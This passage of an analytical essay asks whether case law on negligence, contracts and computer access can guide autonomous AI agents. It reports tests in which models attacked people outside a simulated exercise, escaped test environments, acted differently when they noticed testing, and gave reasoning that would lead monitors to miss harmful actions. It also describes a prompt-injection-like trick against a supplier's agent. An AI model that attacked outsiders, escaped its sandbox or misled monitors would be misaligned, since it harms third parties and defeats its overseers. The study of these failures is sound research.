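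Such reasoning can also mislead anyone who checks the agent's work. Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But Järviniemi and colleagues point to a similar incident in Anthropic's own testing that one of the company's monitors would probably have missed, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. This weakens Shah's 2020 suggestion that society could rely on capable AI police, at least if the police take an agent's stated reasons at face value.

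### One hundred invented exercises

To find out whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and included a chance to attack someone outside the exercise. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise and, when they didn't, the main reason stated in their reasoning. Mythos and Opus models come from Anthropic, and GPT models from OpenAI.

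| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

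Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect records, but their dispositions probably differ. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail, so it might attack if doing so were easier. Holmes's "bad man", who obeys the law only to avoid punishment, would also have a clean record if he were sure to be caught. A developer who counts only breaches would miss this difference between the two models.

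Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also recognized much more often that the exercise was a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are more careful or better at noticing when someone is checking. The difference matters because the hospital's agent has to take care on an ordinary night, when nobody is testing it.

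GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. But a model can also mistake real work for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in July. Järviniemi and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that signs of simulation awareness appeared in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. At that rate, an agent that installs 1,000 hospital updates a year would suspect that about eight of them were simulated.

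The researchers switched off the safeguards against hacking in these experiments too, so the percentages don't predict how often users of a released product would see such attacks. All the tasks were cybersecurity challenges, which reward breaking in. But Anthropic said, in a passage The Indian Express quotes, that the underlying failures aren't necessarily specific to cyber incidents.

### Scoring agents against European law

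*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents follow EU law while doing ordinary work. It gives them harmless requests that they could carry out either legally or illegally, across six areas of law, and compares their actions with what the law permits. The best of seven models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied in about 55% of runs, and the worst, Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B, in about 38%. Larger models didn't reliably comply more often.

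Nobody had asked these agents to break the law, so an agent that did so may not have known the law, may not have thought of it, or may have disregarded it. Giving the agents the text of the relevant regulation helped but didn't guarantee full compliance. The improvement suggests that ignorance caused some of the breaches. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The benchmark is a better test of rules than of standards. Automatic grading requires someone to decide in advance which actions are legal, and each test covers a single step. The benchmark's designers leave for future work longer chains of actions and choices along a continuous range, both of which matter a good deal for reasonable care. An agent makes a choice along a range when it decides whether to test an update for one hour or four. Researchers could test such choices by giving agents a real budget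 and deadline, then asking several hundred people whether each agent had been careful enough.

Case studies give more realistic detail but don't show how often agents misbehave. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists four from July 2026, in which models from several developers did things such as sabotage code and assist fraud. Fraud and sabotage are mostly clear breaches too, so these cases reveal little about how agents behave when the law requires only that they be reasonable.

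### When several agents share the duty

The closest thing to a test of reasonable care is an experiment on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and missing a case is fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

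Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would exceed the budget, at an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so at least half of the sepsis patients would die. The agents therefore had to weigh lives against money, as the Hand formula requires, without a rule that settled the answer.

In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders, all copies of the same model. Teams built from Anthropic's Mythos Preview missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases than the model did alone, a drop of about 59 percentage points in the share caught. The drop was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

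Every coder was the same model as the single agent, so a weaker grasp of why patients' lives matter can't explain the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of it to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else when several people could deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they discovered this, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's estimated advantage fell from 24 points to about 4.

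That calculation may overstate the effect, because the model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to the outcome of each run, although the researchers told it to support every label with a quotation. Some of the behaviour also has an innocent explanation, since developers train agents to stay within their instructions. A coding agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can be dangerous too.

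Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety didn't close the gap either. Nor did requiring coders to report concerns to the manager.
- A group chat helped somewhat with two of the more capable models.
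- Making one coder responsible for safety, with authority to change any part of the program, worked well on three of the five models.
- Combining this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager worked best, and brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

The specification seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work, but it didn't lead them to test more. The safety lead made it more likely that somebody would look at the work as a whole, and Learned Hand's barge needed an attendant for a similar reason. Developers can appoint a safety lead without improving a model's values, though the lead still has to weigh deaths against money.

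The remedies worked less consistently on a second task, building a news recommender that had to attract readers without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at 3 points, so a team's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. The third task was to write consulting proposals, some of them for clients who wanted help with evading sanctions or with predatory lending. Teams of an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote less ethical proposals than the model did alone, but appointing an independent ethics lead made the teams' proposals more ethical than the single model's.

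All the teams in these experiments used Anthropic's models. Srinivasan and colleagues measured success mainly by comparing the teams with a single agent, but a court could find that the single agent had been careless too. A Claude model graded the proposals' ethical compliance using Anthropic's constitution, so a high score doesn't establish that a proposal was lawful.

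## Whether existing case law covers the conduct of autonomous agents

Few disputes about autonomous systems have reached a court. In those that have, judges relied on precedents about a sale of oats, a car park ticket machine and a company that logged in to Facebook for its users. If these precedents extend easily to AI agents, the narrower-problem claim would be considerably stronger, because an agent could treat many unfamiliar situations as versions of familiar ones.

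### A price 250 times too high

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it with software that needed almost no human help. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, and the exchange ran short of orders. The exchange's software then flagged two customers as at risk of defaulting on their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's software had set that price at about 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

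B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

B2C2's software had quoted a price of 10 bitcoin because its main author, Maxime Boonen, had programmed it to use an invented "deep price" when the exchange had no orders to base a price on. He wanted the software to keep running even then.

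Quoine's main defence was mistake. A contract can fail if one side is fundamentally mistaken about its terms and the other side knows it. In the leading case, *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. The farmer could enforce the sale even if he knew of this belief. He would have lost only if he knew the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats.

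In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered ether trades made by computer programs, which nobody at B2C2 knew about until the next morning. The majority readily found that the programs had made binding contracts, since earlier courts had reached similar conclusions about ticket machines and insurance software. Deciding whose knowledge counted was harder. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, and the majority held that for such programs the relevant knowledge is the programmer's.

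The majority asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of the mistake. The trial judge had found this the most troubling part of the case, but he accepted that Boonen chose the deep price to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. The majority agreed that no mistake invalidated the trades, so Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2 by cancelling them.

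### Lord Mance's reasonable trader

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. When two people make a contract, a court considers what each knew about the market at the time, and Mance complained that the majority's approach left this out. Under that approach, Boonen would have lost only if he had foreseen the exchange's breakdown or believed that nobody could ever accept his price except by mistake.

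Mance would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what was happening could have thought the trades resulted from anything but a serious error. B2C2's own staff had no doubt when they saw the trades, and emailed Quoine under the heading "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that nobody had agreed to be bound by what they did when they obviously malfunctioned.

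The majority called this kind of test "wholly artificial", because the traders had chosen to let algorithms make their contracts and hadn't negotiated a chance to review the results. Mance answered that people could also write their own terms to deal with misrepresentation or duress, yet the law protects them when they don't.

The majority's precedent will be hard to apply to an agent built on a language model, because such an agent works out a price while it trades instead of using one that someone typed in, such as 10 bitcoin. Its developers may never have thought about ether. Making the model deterministic wouldn't help, because the developers still wouldn't have chosen the answer. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for computers that could be said to have minds of their own.

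An agent could apply Mance's test more easily, and before it sold anything. It would need hardly any grasp of values to see that something was wrong with a price 250 times the market rate. It would need more judgment if the price were 1.5 times the market rate during a panic, when a reasonable trader might suspect either a mistake or a desperate buyer. But it could often ask the exchange to confirm the price.

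Even the majority's approach might count against an agent that noticed the mistake and sold anyway. The majority said that if the person running a program learns of a mistake and lets the program continue to profit from it, a court should take that knowledge into account. A future court would have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts in the same way when the person running it is asleep.

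### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot suggested he could apply for the reduction after booking. Another page of the airline's website said he couldn't, and the airline refused to refund the difference. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that a small claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

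Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. *Re* (Low, 2024) quotes tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the website. Earlier decisions had mostly dealt with tools that followed a fixed program, and Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the tribunal's decision as an incremental development of that case law.

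Rivers also had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and he held that it hadn't. But the decision doesn't establish how accurate a chatbot has to be. Suppose one answers a million questions a year and gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, a lower error rate than that of the airline's staff. If the airline must still pay for all 100 errors, its liability is in effect strict, as Justice Utter thought the eye doctors' was. If it doesn't have to pay for all of them, somebody has to decide what error rate is reasonable.

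The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* has little authority. Hedley (2024) called it "low-level" and its analysis rather superficial. Still, an agent that answers customers can easily follow it by checking each answer against the company's published policy, which takes diligence but almost no moral judgment.

### Shopping agents at Amazon

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the browser runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages, and the assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next.

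Amazon told Perplexity to stop sending its agents into Amazon's systems, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer without authorization. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had ruled against Power Ventures, which kept accessing Facebook with users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Judge Maxine Chesney relied on that ruling in March 2026 when she found "strong evidence" against Perplexity and barred its agents from Amazon's systems.

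When Perplexity appealed, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Another judge on the panel asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on Perplexity's AI assistant accessing Amazon. The judges acknowledged that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents, in an opinion that McCarthy (2026) quotes at length in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, and that the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon. They distinguished the Facebook case because Perplexity's own servers never communicated with Amazon's.

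The judges had other reasons too. American courts read ambiguous criminal statutes in favour of the accused, and Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The judges also thought it would take the statute far from its purpose of preventing hacking. An agent relying only on the nearest precedent would probably have made the same prediction as Chesney. To predict the appeal court's decision, it would have needed to understand why judges would not want to criminalise people for letting software shop for them.

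The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they left tort claims open. In September the court turned down Amazon's request to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). On 1 December a federal judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

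How the law applies may therefore depend on how engineers route the traffic. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents use. If the assistant works differently on a phone, the August ruling might protect a shopper's request on a laptop but not the same one on the phone. An agent could not learn this through moral understanding, however deep, but a good technical lawyer could explain it.

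Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments in McCarthy's article, thinks the ruling invites courts to examine exactly what the makers of agents do to help their users. He expects a maker that helps too much to become the legally relevant actor at some undefined point, and warns that this could produce inconsistent rulings.

Amazon also has contracts with its customers, which the Ninth Circuit said its ruling didn't impair. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, and showed users a notice that access by an unauthorized agent breaks the conditions they had agreed to. The ruling doesn't settle what a law-following agent should do when it encounters such a notice. The user may be about to break a contract, but that isn't a crime, and contract law isn't among the areas of law that O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize. The agent could stop, or tell the user and let them choose,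 and either would be much easier to defend than disguising itself to continue.

### The argument that existing law is enough

The fullest argument that existing case law can deal with autonomous agents comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of judges, barristers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its final legal statement is dated 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The 130-page statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately, under the private law of England and Wales. It doesn't bind courts, but courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities, as Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* Whittaker was in the expert group that the drafters consulted.

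The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) responds to the problem of novelty by arguing that judges have always extended old concepts to new machines. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* reports that the Taskforce relies on what it calls a "well-developed flexible common law system". The Taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists contract, negligence, product liability, misrepresentation and defamation among the concepts that already give victims a remedy. The Taskforce concludes that England largely doesn't need a special law on AI liability.

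Foreseeability is a harder problem, because people generally aren't liable in negligence for harm that no reasonable person would have expected, and AI systems do unexpected things. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the Taskforce concludes that developers of general-purpose models usually won't be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm.

English precedent covers more of this conduct than one might expect, because the kind of harm has to be foreseeable but the exact way it happens does not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in the explosion. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. Similarly, if a hospital's AI agent corrupts the patient database in a way that no engineer had imagined, its contractor could still have foreseen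 that a bad update might corrupt the database.

According to Pinsent Masons, the Taskforce also takes the view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm the system does while operating autonomously. On this view, autonomy shifts responsibility from one person to another, so the victim still has a remedy. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* notes two findings that might surprise developers. They could be liable for creating a "source of danger", and issuing software updates could help to show that an application's developer had taken on a duty of care.

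The Taskforce also concludes that professionals can be negligent by using AI carelessly or by not using it at all. The Law Gazette notes that a lawyer could be liable for failing to use AI where a professional exercising reasonable care and skill would have used it. The same question arose in 1928 over the tugs without radios. Courts can take the question from these precedents, but they still have to decide when a new tool has become good enough that careful people use it.

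Some points remain uncertain. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* lists vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, among the less straightforward ones. The doctrine normally requires an employee who did wrong, and the law doesn't treat an AI system as a person capable of wrongdoing. A&O Shearman expect evidence and causation to be central to disputes, and recommend that companies keep good records. Young argues in *When chatbots mislead* that the law of misrepresentation depends on human intention and agency, both of which autonomous systems call into question.

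The Taskforce makes a good case that an English court could decide almost any dispute about an AI agent without waiting for Parliament. The narrower-problem claim needs more than this, because an agent has to know the answer before the court gives it. High coverage would require decided cases as well as concepts that judges could use to decide them, and Vos himself said that few cases have reached the courts.

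### Agents that deal with agents

The Singapore case Quoine v B2C2 is the nearest precedent for contracts between machines, but B2C2's program could only post prices, while modern agents can also argue with each other.

Suppose the hospital's agent is renting extra servers from a supplier's agent. It discovers that the supplier's agent will agree to almost any price if a message contains a line that looks like an instruction from the supplier's managers. Sending that line would deceive no human, since nobody reads the messages. A court could compare it to forging a letter, breaking into a computer or picking a lock. All of these are wrongs, so a cautious agent should easily decide not to send the line.

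Suppose a buyer's AI agent finds that the supplier's agent always offers 30% off after the fifth request. This resembles human haggling, in which a buyer may lawfully profit from a seller's impatience. But the discount might be a defect that the supplier would fix at once if it knew, much as David Erb would have read paragraph 34 of the lease had he known about it. Precedents on hard bargaining and on exploiting mistakes both partly fit. The agent has to decide which fit better, and it may have to do so thousands of times before any human notices the pattern.

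### One choice in a thousand places

Courts usually judge carelessness one accident at a time. If 10,000 passengers each lost $650 because of the same chatbot, the losses would total $6.5 million, but few would bother to sue. Product liability law handles this better because it lets a court consider a whole design. The litigation over CrowdStrike's update may eventually provide a closer precedent.

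A less obvious difficulty arises when many copies of one agent make the same choice at the same time. If one hospital's servers crash, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, unless every hospital in the city has just installed the same faulty update. In Learned Hand's terms, the loss from each crash is larger because the others happened too. Testing an update for an hour might then be reasonable if one hospital is installing it but careless if 20 are installing it at once.

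The sensible precaution would be to stagger the updates, with some hospitals waiting until others have finished safely. A technician at a single hospital has rarely had to think about this, so court decisions about technicians offer little guidance on it. An agent that perfectly copied careful technicians would miss the danger of updating all the hospitals at once.

### No mental state to examine

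Many legal tests depend on what someone knew or intended. In the Milwaukee lease case, good faith depended on whether William Orenstein hoped his landlord had forgotten a paragraph of the lease. It isn't clear what a court should look for when an AI agent writes the letters.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe two approaches that participants discussed at their 2025 workshop. Realists try to find out what was actually going on in someone's mind, while interpretivists attribute whatever beliefs and intentions best explain the person's behaviour. The participants were evenly divided about which approach suits humans, but most favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems. Many doubted that AI systems have mental states at all.

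Interpretivism could work rather well in court, because engineers can run an agent again with one fact changed. A court could order this test for an agent, though it could never have tested what Orenstein would have done in 1988 if he had believed that his landlord had just reread the lease. If the agent mentions paragraph 34 when it believes the landlord already knows about it, and leaves it out when it believes the landlord doesn't, its silence looks like a trick. Researchers used a similar method when they replayed the AI Security Institute's exercise with added clarifications. Existing precedents don't cover actors without a human mind, but the evidence about an agent may sometimes be better than what judges are used to.

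Lawmakers can also avoid the question by writing tests that don't depend on intention. O'Keefe and colleagues mention European Commission guidelines on manipulative AI, which cover systems that manipulate people even though no human meant them to. A legislature could write such a test for good faith, but it would have to specify which effects on the other party are unacceptable, and an agent would still have to recognize them.

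### Reasonable human, reasonable AI or accident rate

No court has settled whether to hold an AI agent to the reasonable person standard or to a different one. The workshop report describes several possibilities.

One option is to keep the human standard, because courts and juries know how to use it and language models already come fairly close to people's judgments of what is reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the objection that this standard may be too low, because AI systems should outperform people at many tasks. In the hospital example, a careful technician might test an update for an hour on a spare machine. An agent that did the same would meet the human standard even if it ignored a simulation that would have exposed the fault in three minutes at almost no cost.

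A court could instead ask what a reasonable AI would have done. It would then probably blame the agent for skipping the simulation, and the Hand formula would support this, since running it would have been a tiny burden. But there are no earlier verdicts on what a reasonable AI would do, and AI capabilities change every few months, so evidence about last year's agents might mislead a jury about what to expect from this year's.

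Under another proposal, an AI would be unreasonable if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all humans and AIs doing the same kind of work. This looks like the sort of definite rule that Holmes wanted. Suppose that technicians install 90,000 hospital updates a year and harm 90 patients, while AI agents install 10,000 and harm 5. The combined rate is 95 patients per 100,000 updates, so an agent that harms 70 per 100,000 would pass.

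If agents take over most of the work, the combined accident rate can fall even though nobody's own rate changes. Suppose technicians install 10,000 updates and harm 10 patients, while agents install 90,000 and harm 45. The combined rate falls to 55 per 100,000 updates, and the same agent now fails the standard. Perhaps a standard ought to rise this way. But if a single agent did all the work, its own rate would be the combined rate, so it could never fail, however many patients it harmed.

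The rate also depends on what counts as the same kind of work. An agent that handles only the most dangerous updates could be very careful and still have a bad record. Somebody would have to judge which updates are comparable, as courts already do with precedents.

The statistical test also measures a system's whole record, not a particular decision. It might help a regulator decide whether hospitals should use an agent, but it wouldn't help the agent decide whether to run one more test tonight, because a single update hardly changes the rate.

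Another proposal would have courts examine both the AI and its developer. The more reasonably the AI behaved, the less care the law would require of the developer. This usefully separates the quality of the AI's choices from the quality of the developer's work. But a court would first have to choose one of the other standards to judge how reasonably the AI behaved.

### Two inquiries under existing law

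Regulators are now testing how far existing standards reach. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

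Precedent covers deception fairly well. If a company promised that its agents couldn't leave a test environment and they then did, the FTC could compare the promise with the facts, as it would for any other product. Unfairness is harder, partly because an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer injures someone who was never the company's customer. The closest decisions concern companies with weak data security. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue the hotel group Wyndham for weak security. In 2018 another appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order that the medical laboratory LabMD adopt a reasonable security programme, because the order was too vague about what LabMD had to do. The FTC could meet the same objection if it ordered a developer to make its agents behave reasonably.

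Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests from the EU's AI Act.

The Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". A test that begins in a sealed laboratory and ends on someone else's server raises an open-texture problem much like the truck in Fuller's park, because the developer never intended a real-world test but the damage happened outside the laboratory. Officials will probably have to decide what the exemption is for. It could plausibly be meant to protect freedom to experiment or to protect outsiders, and the two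 purposes lead to different answers here.

### Who pays and what the agent should do

Most of these authorities decide which person or company bears a loss. The Singapore court decided who kept the bitcoin, and the Canadian tribunal decided who paid for a flight. The Ninth Circuit decided whether one company could stop another's product. An agent has to infer from such rulings how it should act.

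Applying existing case law to an agent is fairly easy when the agent does a job that a person used to do, because it can follow the law that would bind that person. Applying precedents about developers is much harder. For example, a duty not to release a "source of danger" applies to people deciding whether to release a model. An agent that is already running can't comply with that duty, and learns little from it about how long to test an update. So even if the Taskforce is right that somebody will always be liable, many of the resulting precedents won't guide the agent.

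An agent that studied only who paid could also learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the software vendor has agreed to cover all the contractor's losses from faulty updates. After a crash, the vendor's insurer pays, and no court ever decides whether the contractor tested long enough. The agreement did not change the danger to patients, but an agent that inferred from the settlement that testing was the vendor's responsibility would test less.

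Some participants at the workshop doubted that insurance would correct this for AI by making carelessness expensive, because insurers don't seem to have improved security practices much in the similar field of cybersecurity.

Court opinions are more useful than settlements because judges usually explain why the losing side should have acted differently. The explanation in Air Canada's case can be turned directly into an instruction to check the policy page. The Singapore case provides no such instruction, because B2C2 won on the basis of what Boonen had in mind when he wrote his program, months before the trades. An agent that sees the same price has no such programmer to consult and has to decide for itself whether an honest trader would sell.
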